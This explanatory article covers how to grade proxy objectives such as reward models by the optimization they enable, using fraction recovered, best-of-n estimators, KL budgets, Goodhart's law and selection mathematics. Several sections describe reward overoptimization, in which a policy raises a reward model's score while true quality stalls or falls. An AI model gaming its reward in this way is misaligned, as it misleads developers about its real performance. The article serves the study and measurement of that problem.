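# Measuring a proxy objective by the optimization it enables

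## Two ways to grade a proxy

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of a goal they cannot easily measure. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosophical study of when this practice does harm, gives several examples: schools use test scores as a proxy for education, governments use GDP for welfare, and many people use step counts for health. In medicine, a proxy is called a surrogate endpoint, which the FDA, the US drug regulator, describes as a trial endpoint that substitutes for directly measuring how patients feel, function or survive. In language model training, the usual proxy is a reward model, a network that scores responses in place of a human judge.

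The usual way to grade a proxy is to take cases where someone has measured or judged the real goal and check how closely the proxy agrees. Another way is to optimize something against the proxy and measure how much the real goal improves. A proxy can do well on the first test and poorly on the second, because agreement is measured across all the cases, while an optimizer runs into some of the proxy's mistakes far more often than others.

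### The parts

The true objective is the quantity one wants to improve. The optimizer is any procedure that raises the proxy score, such as a person picking the top item from a list or a training algorithm adjusting a network's weights. The starting point is the state before anyone applies the proxy. For a language model, this is the base policy, where "policy" is the field's term for the model seen as a distribution over possible responses. Optimization pressure is how hard the optimizer pushes the proxy score up. Keeping the best of a thousand candidates applies more pressure than keeping the better of two.

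The improvement grade can use either of two natural baselines. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the best achievable true value minus the true value reached by maximizing the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the true value at the starting point minus the true value reached by maximizing the proxy. When the ideal loss is positive and the actual loss is negative, maximizing the proxy improves on the starting point but falls short of the best achievable value. The fraction recovered combines both baselines in one number. It is the gain in the true objective from optimizing the proxy, divided by the gain from optimizing the true objective itself with the same optimizer and budget.

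### Five options and two proxies

Suppose five options have true values 1 to 5. A random pick yields 3 on average and the best pick yields 5, so the largest possible gain is 2. Proxy A swaps the scores of the two worst options and scores the rest correctly. Proxy B does the same with the two best.

| True value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under proxy A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
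| Score under proxy B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Five options make ten pairs, and each proxy orders nine of them correctly. Each also has a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, so the two proxies are identical on both measures of agreement. But the top-scored option under A is worth 5, which is the whole possible gain, and the top-scored option under B is worth 4, which is half of it.

How far apart A and B are depends on the pressure. Let chance draw a shortlist of different options, and let someone pick the one on the shortlist with the highest proxy score:

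| Options on the shortlist | Average true value, picking by the truth | Picking by A | Picking by B | Fraction recovered, A | Fraction recovered, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 100% | 80% |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 100% | 67% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 100% | 50% |

With a shortlist of two options, A and B tie, because the one pair that each proxy misorders comes up a tenth of the time and misordering it loses one point. With three or more, A's error stops mattering, because the shortlist always contains something better than the two options A misorders. B's error matters more as the shortlist grows, because a longer shortlist is more likely to contain both of the top two options. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a proxy orders correctly, in effect tests the proxy on shortlists of two, while most optimizers work with much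 longer ones.

In the last two rows, going from four options to five raises the average proxy score of B's pick from 4.8 to 5 but lowers its average true value from 4.2 to 4.0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this overoptimization, which means optimizing a proxy past the point where it helps the true objective. The example is contrived to put each proxy's whole error in one place. Whether real proxies err mostly near the top or mostly near the bottom has to be determined by experiment.

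### How a reward model works

A reward model starts from comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, laid out the procedure for summaries of Reddit posts. They showed labelers pairs of summaries of the same post and recorded which one each labeler preferred. Then they fitted a network that gives each summary a single number r, by minimizing the average over all comparisons of

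−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In effect the model treats the difference between two scores as the log odds that a labeler would prefer the first summary. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 2 means about 88%. Only differences count, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model.

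The fitted score then replaces the labelers. One can generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score, or use reinforcement learning to make the policy more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Stiennon and colleagues did both. In training, they subtracted a penalty from the score for moving away from the base policy, partly to keep the summaries similar to those used to fit the reward model.

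For mathematics and programming, developers often reward a model when its final answer matches a reference answer or its code passes a set of tests, instead of relying on human comparisons. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) points out that these "verifiable" rewards are often imperfect proxies too, since an answer check usually skips the intermediate steps and no set of unit tests is complete.

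### Best-of-n and the distance moved

Best-of-n is the simplest optimizer in use. It draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It needs no training, and the optimization pressure increases with n, starting from none at n = 1.

Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far an optimized policy π has moved from a base policy π₀. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the optimizer only restricts the base policy to a set of responses that the base policy would have produced with probability p, the divergence is −log p. For example, if the optimizer always takes the top one of five equally likely options, the divergence is log 5, or about 1.6 nats.

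Best-of-n does something like taking the top 1/n of the distribution, which suggests a figure near log n. The usual formula is slightly lower:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Each response has a percentile u in the proxy's ranking. Under the base policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1, so the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. Since log u averages −1/n, the divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

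The formula gives about 1.8 nats at n = 16 and about 5.9 at n = 1,000. Because this growth is so slow, best-of-n is suited only to light optimization. In a 2022 post on the mathematics of the method, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to reach 10 nats.

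The formula is only an upper bound, although papers long treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most produce the good output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is too high in this case because the n draws contain repeats. It is close when every response is rare enough that n draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice, as is usually true of long free-form answers. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derived the same bound by a different method.

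KL divergence is a reasonable measure of optimization pressure when the optimizer stays the same, but it is misleading across optimizers. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect on the score, and they note that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward. Comparing two proxies at the same KL divergence therefore means little unless the same method produced both policies.

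### What each grade costs and what it misses

Stiennon and colleagues applied both grades to the same metrics, including ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the overlap in wording between a summary and a human-written reference. On pairs of summaries from their supervised models, ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time. On pairs from the model they had trained with human feedback, ROUGE's agreement dropped to about 50%, which is chance level, while their larger reward model still agreed with labelers 62% of the time. For the improvement grade, they ran best-of-n against ROUGE and against three reward models, with n up to 2,048, and had people judge the winning summaries. Quality peaked earlier, and at a much lower level, under ROUGE than under any of the reward models. They called optimizing against a metric in this way a natural way to evaluate it.

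Here the metrics rank in the same order under both grades, which is unsurprising given the wide gap between them. The harder cases are proxies with nearly equal agreement. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that reward models of similar accuracy can lead to policies of quite different quality.

Agreement remains the standard grade for practical reasons, and Shang and colleagues still describe ranking accuracy as the primary metric for reward models. Measuring agreement takes a fixed set of labelled pairs and one pass of the reward model over them. It requires people's preferences between responses, but not access to the true objective. The improvement grade requires an optimization run, which takes a lot of compute. In 2020, reinforcement learning on the larger summarization model took roughly 320 GPU-days. Someone must then measure the true objective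 on the result. Wen and colleagues add that one cannot tell from a disappointing policy alone whether the reward model or the optimizer was at fault.

Accuracy weighs every misordered pair equally, so it cannot separate A from B. It also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model can order every pair correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. Accuracy also depends on the set of pairs used to measure it, which other models often wrote. ROUGE's agreement, for example, fell from one set of summaries to another. The improvement grade depends on the optimizer, the starting policy and the amount of optimization pressure. A single figure for "how good this proxy is" leaves out all of these conditions.

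Because the true objective is expensive to measure, researchers build a stand-in for it. Gao and colleagues took one large reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true objective. They used it to label comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized against the smaller models. Scoring a response with the gold model takes very little compute, so they could measure the gold reward at every level of optimization pressure. But the gold model stands in for people, who may differ from any reward model in ways that reward models do not differ from one another.

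### Goodhart's law

The general worry about proxies has a name from economics. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version runs: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, split it into four mechanisms, which often occur together:

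- Regressional: choosing the highest proxy scores also selects for the errors in the proxy, so the winners are worse than their scores suggest.
- Extremal: strong selection reaches unusual cases in which the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: someone intervenes to raise the proxy, and the intervention breaks the link that made the proxy informative, as when a teacher alters the grades.
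- Adversarial: other people with their own aims learn what the proxy is and game it, like the cobra breeders of colonial India in the (possibly apocryphal) story of a bounty on dead snakes.

Manheim and Garrabrant regard only one of the four forms, the regressional, as unavoidable, because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal among its highest scores.

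## How the fraction recovered is defined and computed

Computing the fraction recovered takes two runs from the same base policy π₀ with identical settings, one against the proxy and one against the true objective. If J(π) is the average true reward of a policy's responses, then

fraction recovered = (J(π after optimizing the proxy) − J(π₀)) / (J(π after optimizing the truth) − J(π₀))

Wen and colleagues proposed this formula for reward models and called it the normalised drop ratio. Higher values are better, although the name suggests a loss. A value of 1 means optimizing the proxy worked as well as optimizing the true objective, 0 means it didn't improve the policy, and a negative value means it made the policy worse.

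The fraction recovered does not depend on the units or zero point of the true reward, because an added constant cancels in the subtractions and a scale factor cancels in the division. This is convenient when another reward model is used as the true reward, since its zero point is arbitrary. The proxy's own score does not appear in the formula. Under best-of-n, the proxy affects the result only through its ranking of the responses to each prompt.

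The fraction recovered is at most 1 under best-of-n, because no selection rule can do better than choosing the sample with the highest true reward. Reinforcement learning can produce a fraction above 1, because training on the true reward does not always find the best policy, and training on some proxies may improve a policy faster. Wen and colleagues found more extreme ratios with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) than with best-of-n.

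The ratio also depends on which of two reward models is treated as the truth. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models and treated each in turn as the truth for the other nine, giving 90 pairings. Swapping the two models' roles changed the ratio, though it cannot change their pairwise agreement, which is the share of pairs they order the same way.

### Regret within a KL budget

Wen and colleagues derived the ratio as a practical substitute for another quantity, regret, which fixes how far the policy may move:

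regret = (best J − J(π)) / (best J − worst J)

Here "best" and "worst" mean the best and worst among all policies within a chosen KL divergence of the base policy. A regret of 0 is ideal and 1 is the worst possible.

In the earlier example with five options worth 1 to 5, a budget of log 5 allows every policy, so the best J is 5 and the worst is 1. Always taking the option proxy B ranks highest yields 4, for a regret of 0.25. Picking at random yields 3, for a regret of 0.5. The fractions recovered are 0.5 and 0 respectively, because that measure counts only improvement over the starting point, which here is picking at random.

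Regret also compares the policy with the best policy within the budget, while the fraction recovered compares it with the best that the same optimizer could find. A weak optimizer therefore produces high regret even with a perfect proxy. Wen and colleagues set regret aside because nobody has access to the optimal policy and it is hard to make a training run end at a chosen KL divergence.

### Two related measures

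The capture index needs no run against the truth. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, compute it from a single run against the proxy:

capture index = 1 − (gain in true reward / gain in proxy score)

The term "rent" comes from the economics of regulation. In the analogy, the policy is a firm, the proxy is its regulator, and rent is proxy reward without matching true reward. As a share of the proxy's gain, rent is 0 when true reward rises by the same amount, 1 when true reward does not change, and above 1 when true reward falls.

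Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, use a whole curve instead of an end point. They run best-of-n at many values of n and plot both the true reward and the proxy score against x, the square root of the KL divergence. To each set of points they fit a curve of the form x(α − βx), which Gao and colleagues had found to suit best-of-n. If f is the fitted curve for the true reward and g the one for the proxy, then

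degree of overoptimization = ∫|f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫f(x) dx

with both integrals running from 0 to the largest distance reached. The value is 0 when the curves coincide. Wen and colleagues use the same phrase for a different quantity, the average true reward divided by the average proxy score. If both averages start at zero, their quantity equals one minus the capture index.

Suppose the true reward and the proxy score both start at 0. Optimizing the true reward raises it to 1.8. Optimizing the proxy raises the true reward to 1.2 and the proxy score to 2.4.

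| Measure | Value in this case | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction recovered | 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67 | A run against the proxy and a run against the truth |
| Capture index | 1 − 1.2 / 2.4 = 0.5 | A run against the proxy, with both scores on one scale |
| Degree of overoptimization | 1.0 or 0.5, depending on the path | The proxy run at every level of pressure, with both scores on one scale |

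In the last row, the degree also depends on how the scores change between the end points. If both scores rise in straight lines, the area between them equals the area under the true curve, and the degree is 1.0. If the true reward rises as fast as the proxy at first and then gradually levels off at 1.2, the degree is 0.5.

The fraction recovered is useful for choosing between proxies because it shows how much of the attainable improvement each one delivers. When a proxy score is rising, the capture index shows how much of the rise to believe. The degree of overoptimization summarizes how misleading the proxy score is across the whole range of optimization pressure. These three measures can disagree. For example, if a cautious run raises both the proxy score and the true score by 0.3, its capture index is a perfect 0, but it has recovered only 17% of the possible improvement of 1.8.

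Wang and colleagues report enough to compute both ratios for a small Qwen model. The model's true reward, measured in standard deviations from a reference average, started near 0.48. It reached 1.67 after training against the proxy and 2.24 after training against the true reward. The fraction recovered is therefore about 0.68, and the capture index for the proxy run was 0.41.

### Putting two scores on one scale

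Doubling every proxy score in the worked case would leave the proxy's ranking of responses unchanged and the fraction recovered at 0.67, but it would raise the capture index from 0.5 to 0.75. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the plain gap between proxy and true reward also changes with the proxy's units and offset, and recommends reporting the two scores separately in addition to the gap.

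Researchers put reward model scores on a common scale in different ways. Wang and colleagues standardize every reward model on one reference set, the pooled responses of their three starting policies. Gao and colleagues shift each reward model so that the base policy's mean score is 0, and scale the gold scores to unit variance. They then rescale each proxy until its score differences give well-calibrated preference probabilities. Capture indices computed under different conventions are not directly comparable.

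*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measures the area under the gap over the course of training, counting only the periods when the proxy's relative gain is larger. To put the rewards on a common scale, it divides each by the magnitude of its starting value. This is reasonable for accuracy, which has a natural zero, but many reward models don't have one. Adding a constant to all of such a model's scores would change the measure without changing any rankings.

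### Computing the curve from one pool of responses

The obvious way to measure best-of-n is to run it many times with fresh responses and average the gold rewards of the winners. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls this very wasteful, because the responses drawn for one value of n are not reused for the others. The usual alternative comes from an appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a language model that answers questions by browsing the web. It works as follows:

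1. Draw a pool of N responses to a prompt from the base policy, and give each one a proxy score and a gold score.
2. Sort the pool by proxy score, lowest first.
3. For the chosen n, give the response at rank i the weight C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Ranks below n get no weight.
4. Multiply each gold score by its weight and add up the results. The sum is the expected gold reward of best-of-n under the proxy.
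5. Sort the same pool by gold score and repeat steps 3 and 4, to get the expected gold reward when the truth does the picking.
6. Average both results over all prompts, subtract the plain average gold score from each, and divide the first difference by the second.

A response's weight is the chance that it ranks highest among n responses chosen from the pool. There are C(N, n) ways to choose them. The response at rank i ranks highest in C(i−1, n−1) of those ways, because the other n − 1 must all come from the i − 1 responses below it.

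The earlier five-option table comes from this formula. With N = 5 and n = 3 there are ten possible shortlists. Counting ranks from the lowest, the options ranked third, fourth and fifth win 1, 3 and 6 of them. Proxy B puts the options worth 3, 5 and 4 in those ranks, so its expected value is 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.2. Ranking by true value gives 4.5 and a random pick gives 3, so the fraction recovered is (4.2 − 3) / (4.5 − 3), or 80%.

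The estimate is unbiased because any n members of the pool are themselves a fair sample of n draws. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves this for the case where the true score is used to select the response, and gives a way to compute the weights without very large binomial coefficients. The same pool works for every n up to N, but the estimates get noisier as n approaches N. The highest-ranked response has a weight of n/N, so at n = N the estimate for a prompt uses only that response.

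Ties need careful handling if the proxy gives whole-number grades. Shah and Li (2026) point out in *Holdout Best-of-N* that sorting alone lets the arbitrary order of the list decide which tied response gets the larger weight. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) applies the estimator to image generators and gives every image in a tied group the group's average verdict, which is equivalent to breaking the tie at random.

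When the true reward only marks responses right or wrong, selecting by it succeeds whenever at least one of the n responses is right. This success rate is called pass@n in coding benchmarks. If a single response is right 40% of the time, the proxy's pick is right 55% of the time, and pass@n is 70%, the proxy recovers 15 of a possible 30 percentage points, or half of the possible gain.

The result also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Wen and colleagues tried a small version of the measure, best-of-5, in which they averaged the ratios for individual prompts. This gives prompts with almost nothing to gain the same weight as the rest. Suppose a proxy recovers 0.2 of a possible 2.0 on one prompt and all of a possible 0.1 on another. The ratios average 55%, but the proxy has recovered only 0.3 of a possible 2.1 in total, or 14%. The ratio is also undefined for any prompt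 whose responses are all equally good.

Reinforcement learning has no equivalent shortcut, so researchers have to train one policy on the proxy and another on the gold reward, then score the outputs of both.

### Choosing a gold standard

In most experiments the gold reward is another reward model, and so a proxy itself. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models, one built on a Qwen model and the other on a Llama model, which agreed on 91% of a set of test pairs. Both belong to the Skywork series, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be. Two judges from the Gemma family agreed with the averaged gold reward on 85% and 86% of the pairs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed on 87% of the pairs it decided. All of these figures measure pairwise agreement, which can miss the errors that optimization finds.

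Outside judges provide a better check on the improvement. Wang and colleagues had the Gemma judges compare each trained policy's responses with the starting policy's. The policy trained on the proxy won 66.6% of the time, and the one trained on the gold reward won 75.7%. The starting policy would win 50% against itself, so the proxy recovered 16.6 of a possible 25.7 percentage points, or 65%. Win rates and reward scores are different kinds of quantity, but this result is close to the 68% computed from gold reward scores.

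Training a policy on the gold reward increases whatever that reward wrongly favours, and the same reward then grades the policy, so the denominator comes out too large. This alone would make the fraction recovered too low. But a proxy trained on the gold model's labels learns some of the gold model's errors, which inflates the numerator too, so the net direction of the error is uncertain.

Random noise in the gold scores has a similar effect. If five equally good responses each get one human rating with independent, normally distributed noise, the highest rating will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, so picking by rating seems to produce a gain where none is possible. Shah and Li remove this bias by collecting several scores for each response, picking the winner with all but one of them, and grading it with the one left out. They do this for each score in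 turn and average the results. They also prove that no method can evaluate the winner without bias while using every score for selection, unless someone scores the winner again. The drawback of their method is that it evaluates a slightly different selector, which uses one fewer score per response.

An older approach, used in *WebGPT*, is to grade best-of-n winners with a validation reward model trained on a different part of the comparison data. This catches errors specific to the training sample of the reward model that selected the winners, but not errors that the labelers make consistently, since both models learn those.

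Kim and colleagues avoided much of the problem by using math problems, whose final answers they could check. They computed the degree of overoptimization twice for each reward model, once using correctness as the true reward and once using the strongest reward model in their collection. Checking answers avoids disputes about taste, but it works only for tasks with checkable answers, and a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning.

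### Separating the proxy from the optimizer

Kim and colleagues question evaluation by training a policy because the outcome depends on ad hoc choices of algorithm, computing budget and hyperparameters. They give the same warning about their own measure.

Dividing by the gain from a gold-reward run with identical settings partly corrects for the effect of the optimizer, because a weak optimizer shrinks both gains and may hardly change their ratio. But a learning rate or KL penalty that works well for the gold reward may be badly matched to a proxy with a different spread of scores, and this mismatch will lower the proxy's fraction recovered.

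Best-of-n leaves much less room for this, since it has no training settings to mismatch and puts every reward model under the same optimization pressure at a given n. But it can't move the policy as far as reinforcement learning can. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-256 moved the policy at most 4.5 nats of KL divergence from its starting point, while reinforcement learning moved the Qwen policies more than 110. KL divergence exaggerates this difference, but a proxy that performs well under best-of-n has still not been tested on the unusual responses that a long training run can produce.

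### Small gains

The fraction recovered becomes unreliable when its denominator, the largest possible gain, is small. An error of 0.05 in the measured gain from the proxy changes the fraction by about 0.03 if the largest possible gain is 1.8, but by 0.5 if it is 0.1. The largest possible gain is small when n is small, early in training, and whenever the base policy is already close to the best that the optimizer can reach.

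Wang and colleagues compute the capture index only where the proxy score has risen by at least 0.25 standard deviations. Some of their runs fell below this threshold at a point they needed for a comparison, so they interpolated the two gains between neighbouring checkpoints and then divided, instead of interpolating the ratio. Publishing the two gains next to the ratio takes no extra work and lets readers see whether a fraction of 0.5 is half of a large improvement or half of almost nothing.

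### What it costs

Kim and colleagues drew 1,024 responses to each of 500 problems, so measuring one reward model took more than 500,000 inferences. Wen and colleagues report that the best-of-n part of their study required sampling and scoring nearly 35 million responses, from 2,733 prompts, 1,280 responses per prompt and ten reward models. Reinforcement learning takes more compute for each proxy tested. Wang and colleagues used 67 GPU-hours on scoring for best-of-n and 362 on twelve training runs, with models of only one to two billion parameters.

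A reward model can supply the gold scores with an ordinary amount of computing, but people would have to provide a prohibitive number of labels. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed to one true label per prompt. For each prompt, the method takes one labelled response from the base policy and finds its percentile u in the proxy's ranking by comparing it with unlabelled responses. Best-of-n is about n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as the base policy to return that response, so the method weights its label by that amount. It then uses a separate model's predictions of the true reward to reduce the noise.

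The method works well at low optimization pressure. In a simulation, its 95% confidence intervals were 0.052 wide at n = 8 but 0.455 wide at n = 256, where almost all the weight falls on the few labelled responses near the top of the proxy's ranking. Using the predicted rewards alone gave very narrow intervals that never contained the true value, with an error of 0.369 at n = 256.

One label per prompt is enough for the numerator of the fraction recovered, but not for the denominator, which depends on where each response stands in the true ranking. With human judgement as the truth, someone would have to rate every response in the pool. The capture index does not require this, since it needs true scores only for the starting policy and the optimized one.

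## The mathematics of selecting on an imperfect measure

Measuring the fraction recovered takes two optimization runs and many true scores, so it would be useful to predict it from quantities that are easier to measure. If the true value and the proxy score are jointly normal, the fraction recovered exactly equals their correlation at every level of optimization pressure. Otherwise, the correlation can greatly overestimate the fraction, depending mainly on how often the proxy makes very large errors and which options it makes them on.

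### When correlation is the right grade

Let V be the true value of a response and U its proxy score, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. If V and U are jointly normal with correlation r, the responses with proxy score u have an average true value of r·u. Let e(n) be the expected value of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. e(n) is about 0.56 for n = 2, 1.77 for n = 16 and 3.24 for n = 1,000.

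Best-of-n selection on the proxy picks a response whose proxy score averages e(n), so its true value averages r·e(n). Selecting on the true value instead gives an average true value of e(n), so the ratio of the proxy's result to this one is r for every n.

Hubert Brogden, a personnel researcher for the US Army, published this result in 1946 as a way to interpret selection tests. *A New Coefficient* (Brogden, 1949) restates it and defines the fraction recovered, which it calls "selective efficiency", as the gain in average job performance from hiring by test score instead of at random, divided by the gain from hiring the same number of people by job performance itself.

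In Brogden's version, which does not assume normality, selective efficiency equals the correlation at every cutoff if the average true value rises linearly with the proxy score and the two distributions have the same shape. Where these conditions did not hold, Brogden computed the ratio directly. In a worked example, 51 cases have an average true score of 4.00. The 12 with the highest predictor scores average 4.91 and the 12 with the highest true scores average 6.02, so selective efficiency is 0.91 / 2.02, or 0.45.

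The five-option example doesn't meet the straight-line condition, so proxies A and B recover different shares of the possible gain despite having the same correlation. Under proxy B, for instance, the true value falls from 5 to 4 as the score rises from 4 to 5.

A proxy that has a correlation of 0.5 with the true value recovers 50% of the possible gain. People often square the correlation to get the share of variance explained, here 25%, which understates how useful the proxy is for selection. *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness* (Oh and Le, 2024) makes this argument about hiring tests. A test with a correlation of 0.4 is twice as useful as one with 0.2, but squaring the correlations makes it look four times as useful.

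### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders face the same problem, because they cannot observe the genetic value that a parent will pass on. Their standard formula, as *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* presents it, is

R = i · r · σ

where R is the gain from selection and σ is the standard deviation of true breeding values. The accuracy r is the correlation between true and estimated breeding values. The selection intensity i is how far the selected candidates lie above average on the estimate, in standard deviations. A breeder who could select on the true values would have r = 1, so the fraction recovered is again r.

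*Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes* credits the main derivation to the statistician William Cochran, and notes that the equation strictly applies only to a single population with the same correlation throughout. This restriction matters for language models, because each prompt has its own population of responses. If prompt j has correlation r_j and its responses' true values have standard deviation σ_j, the fraction recovered over all prompts is

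Σ r_j σ_j / Σ σ_j

under joint normality within each prompt. Prompts whose responses differ most in quality therefore count most. A correlation computed by pooling responses across prompts can be much higher than this, since a proxy may be good at telling easy prompts from hard ones, which does not help anyone choose between two answers to the same prompt.

### From pairwise accuracy to correlation

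Under joint normality, pairwise accuracy and correlation carry the same information:

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

To see why, take two random responses. Their differences in proxy score and in true value are jointly normal, again with correlation r. The proxy orders the pair correctly when these differences have the same sign. After both are rescaled to unit variance, the true difference is r·a + √(1 − r²)·b, where a is the proxy difference and b is an independent standard normal variable. The point (a, b) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and the signs agree for directions covering an angle of π + 2·arcsin(r) out of the full 2π.

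| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation, and so fraction recovered |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to 71% of the possible gain, even though it is only halfway between guessing and perfection. The conversion assumes that the pairs come from the policy to be optimized and that the labels give the true order. Random mistakes in the labels make the proxy look less accurate than it is.

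### Quality against quantity

The gain from best-of-n is r·e(n), and e(n) grows slowly, so a weaker proxy needs many more candidates to produce the same gain. With r = 0.9, selecting from 16 candidates gains about 1.59 standard deviations. With r = 0.5, the same gain requires roughly 800 candidates.

With r = 0.5 and 1,000 candidates, the gain is 1.62. Raising r to 0.6 increases the gain to 1.94. Keeping r at 0.5 and using 10,000 candidates has almost the same effect, with a gain of 1.93.

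Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, apply similar reasoning to drug discovery. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though the tools improved greatly. Combinatorial chemistry, for instance, increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold. Scannell and Bosley model a screening test and the eventual clinical outcome as jointly normal, and calculate what share of the molecules that pass the test would succeed. This measure differs from the average gain, but the trade-off between the correlation and the number of molecules screened looks similar. Across much of the range they examined, changing the correlation by 0.1 has a larger effect than changing the number of molecules screened by a factor of ten. When the correlation is very low, screening several orders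 of magnitude more molecules hardly helps.

Adding more tests does not easily make up for poor ones. In one set of simulations, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 produced a higher share of true successes than two tests at 0.7 or three at 0.6. It also required screening 14 molecules for each success found, compared with 33 for the two tests and 70 for the three.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that screening might have got worse because the most predictive disease models lead to cures, so researchers stop using them and are left with the diseases that have poor models. Their calculations show that a small fall in average correlation could be enough to cancel the technological gains, but not that such a fall happened. They say that estimates of these correlations are educated guesses at best. When they repeated the analysis with other distributions, the results were often similar but sometimes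 different.

### Weak pressure and the covariance identity

We can describe how optimization begins with a much weaker assumption than normality. Suppose that, instead of using best-of-n, the optimizer multiplies the base policy's probability of each response by exp(b·U) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here b is the pressure, and b = 0 leaves the base policy unchanged. The resulting policy maximizes the average proxy score minus β times the KL divergence, with b = 1/β, so it is also the ideal end point of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

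Writing E_b for an average under the reweighted policy and E₀ for one under the base policy,

E_b[V] = E₀[V·exp(bU)] / E₀[exp(bU)]

Differentiating this ratio with respect to b gives

dE_b[V]/db = E_b[UV] − E_b[U]·E_b[V] = Cov_b(U, V)

The true value V changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy U under the current policy. Replacing V with U gives the variance of U, which is never negative, so the proxy score never falls. The true value rises while the covariance is positive, peaks when the covariance reaches zero, and falls once it turns negative. The same identity holds for any measurable trait of a response, which makes it useful for forecasting specific failures.

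The starting slope gives the fraction recovered at low pressure. For small b, the KL divergence from the base policy is about b²·Var(U)/2. A small KL budget k therefore allows b = √(2k)/σ_U, where σ_U is the standard deviation of the proxy score, and the gain in true value is √(2k)·r·σ_V. Optimizing the true value directly with the same budget gains √(2k)·σ_V. For any finite set of responses, whatever their distribution, the fraction recovered therefore starts at r, the correlation under the base policy.

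In the jointly normal case, reweighting shifts the averages of U and V but not their covariance, so the fraction stays at r. In the five-option example, proxy B's covariance with the truth starts at 1.8 and changes with reweighting. The average true value rises from 3 to a peak of about 4.11 near b = 1.5, then declines towards 4. At the peak, the gain from moving probability away from the three worst options exactly offsets the loss from preferring the option worth 4 to the option worth 5.

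Best-of-n starts slightly differently because it uses only the proxy's ranking. With n = 2, a response at percentile u of that ranking becomes 2u times as likely, so the gain is twice the covariance between true value and proxy percentile. Scores and ranks coincide in the five-option example, which is why both proxies recover 90% with a shortlist of two. If a proxy occasionally gives absurdly high scores, the correlation of raw scores can differ greatly from the correlation of ranks.

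### Independent errors and their tails

The proxy is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kwa and Thomas (2023) study what happens to V when an optimizer keeps only options with U above a threshold t, as t rises. They assume X is independent of V, so good and bad options have the same distribution of errors.

Under that assumption, selection multiplies the original density of V at each value v by P(X > t − v), the chance that the error is large enough to lift the option over the threshold. A better option can clear the threshold with a smaller error, so this factor never decreases as v rises. Selecting on the proxy therefore cannot lower the average of V. How much it raises the average depends on how steeply the factor rises with v.

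The simplest case is a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Distribution of the error | Factor at v = 1 relative to v = 0 | Average true value as t grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Grows without limit | Approaches the maximum, 1 |
| Exponential | Stays constant | Levels off below 1 |
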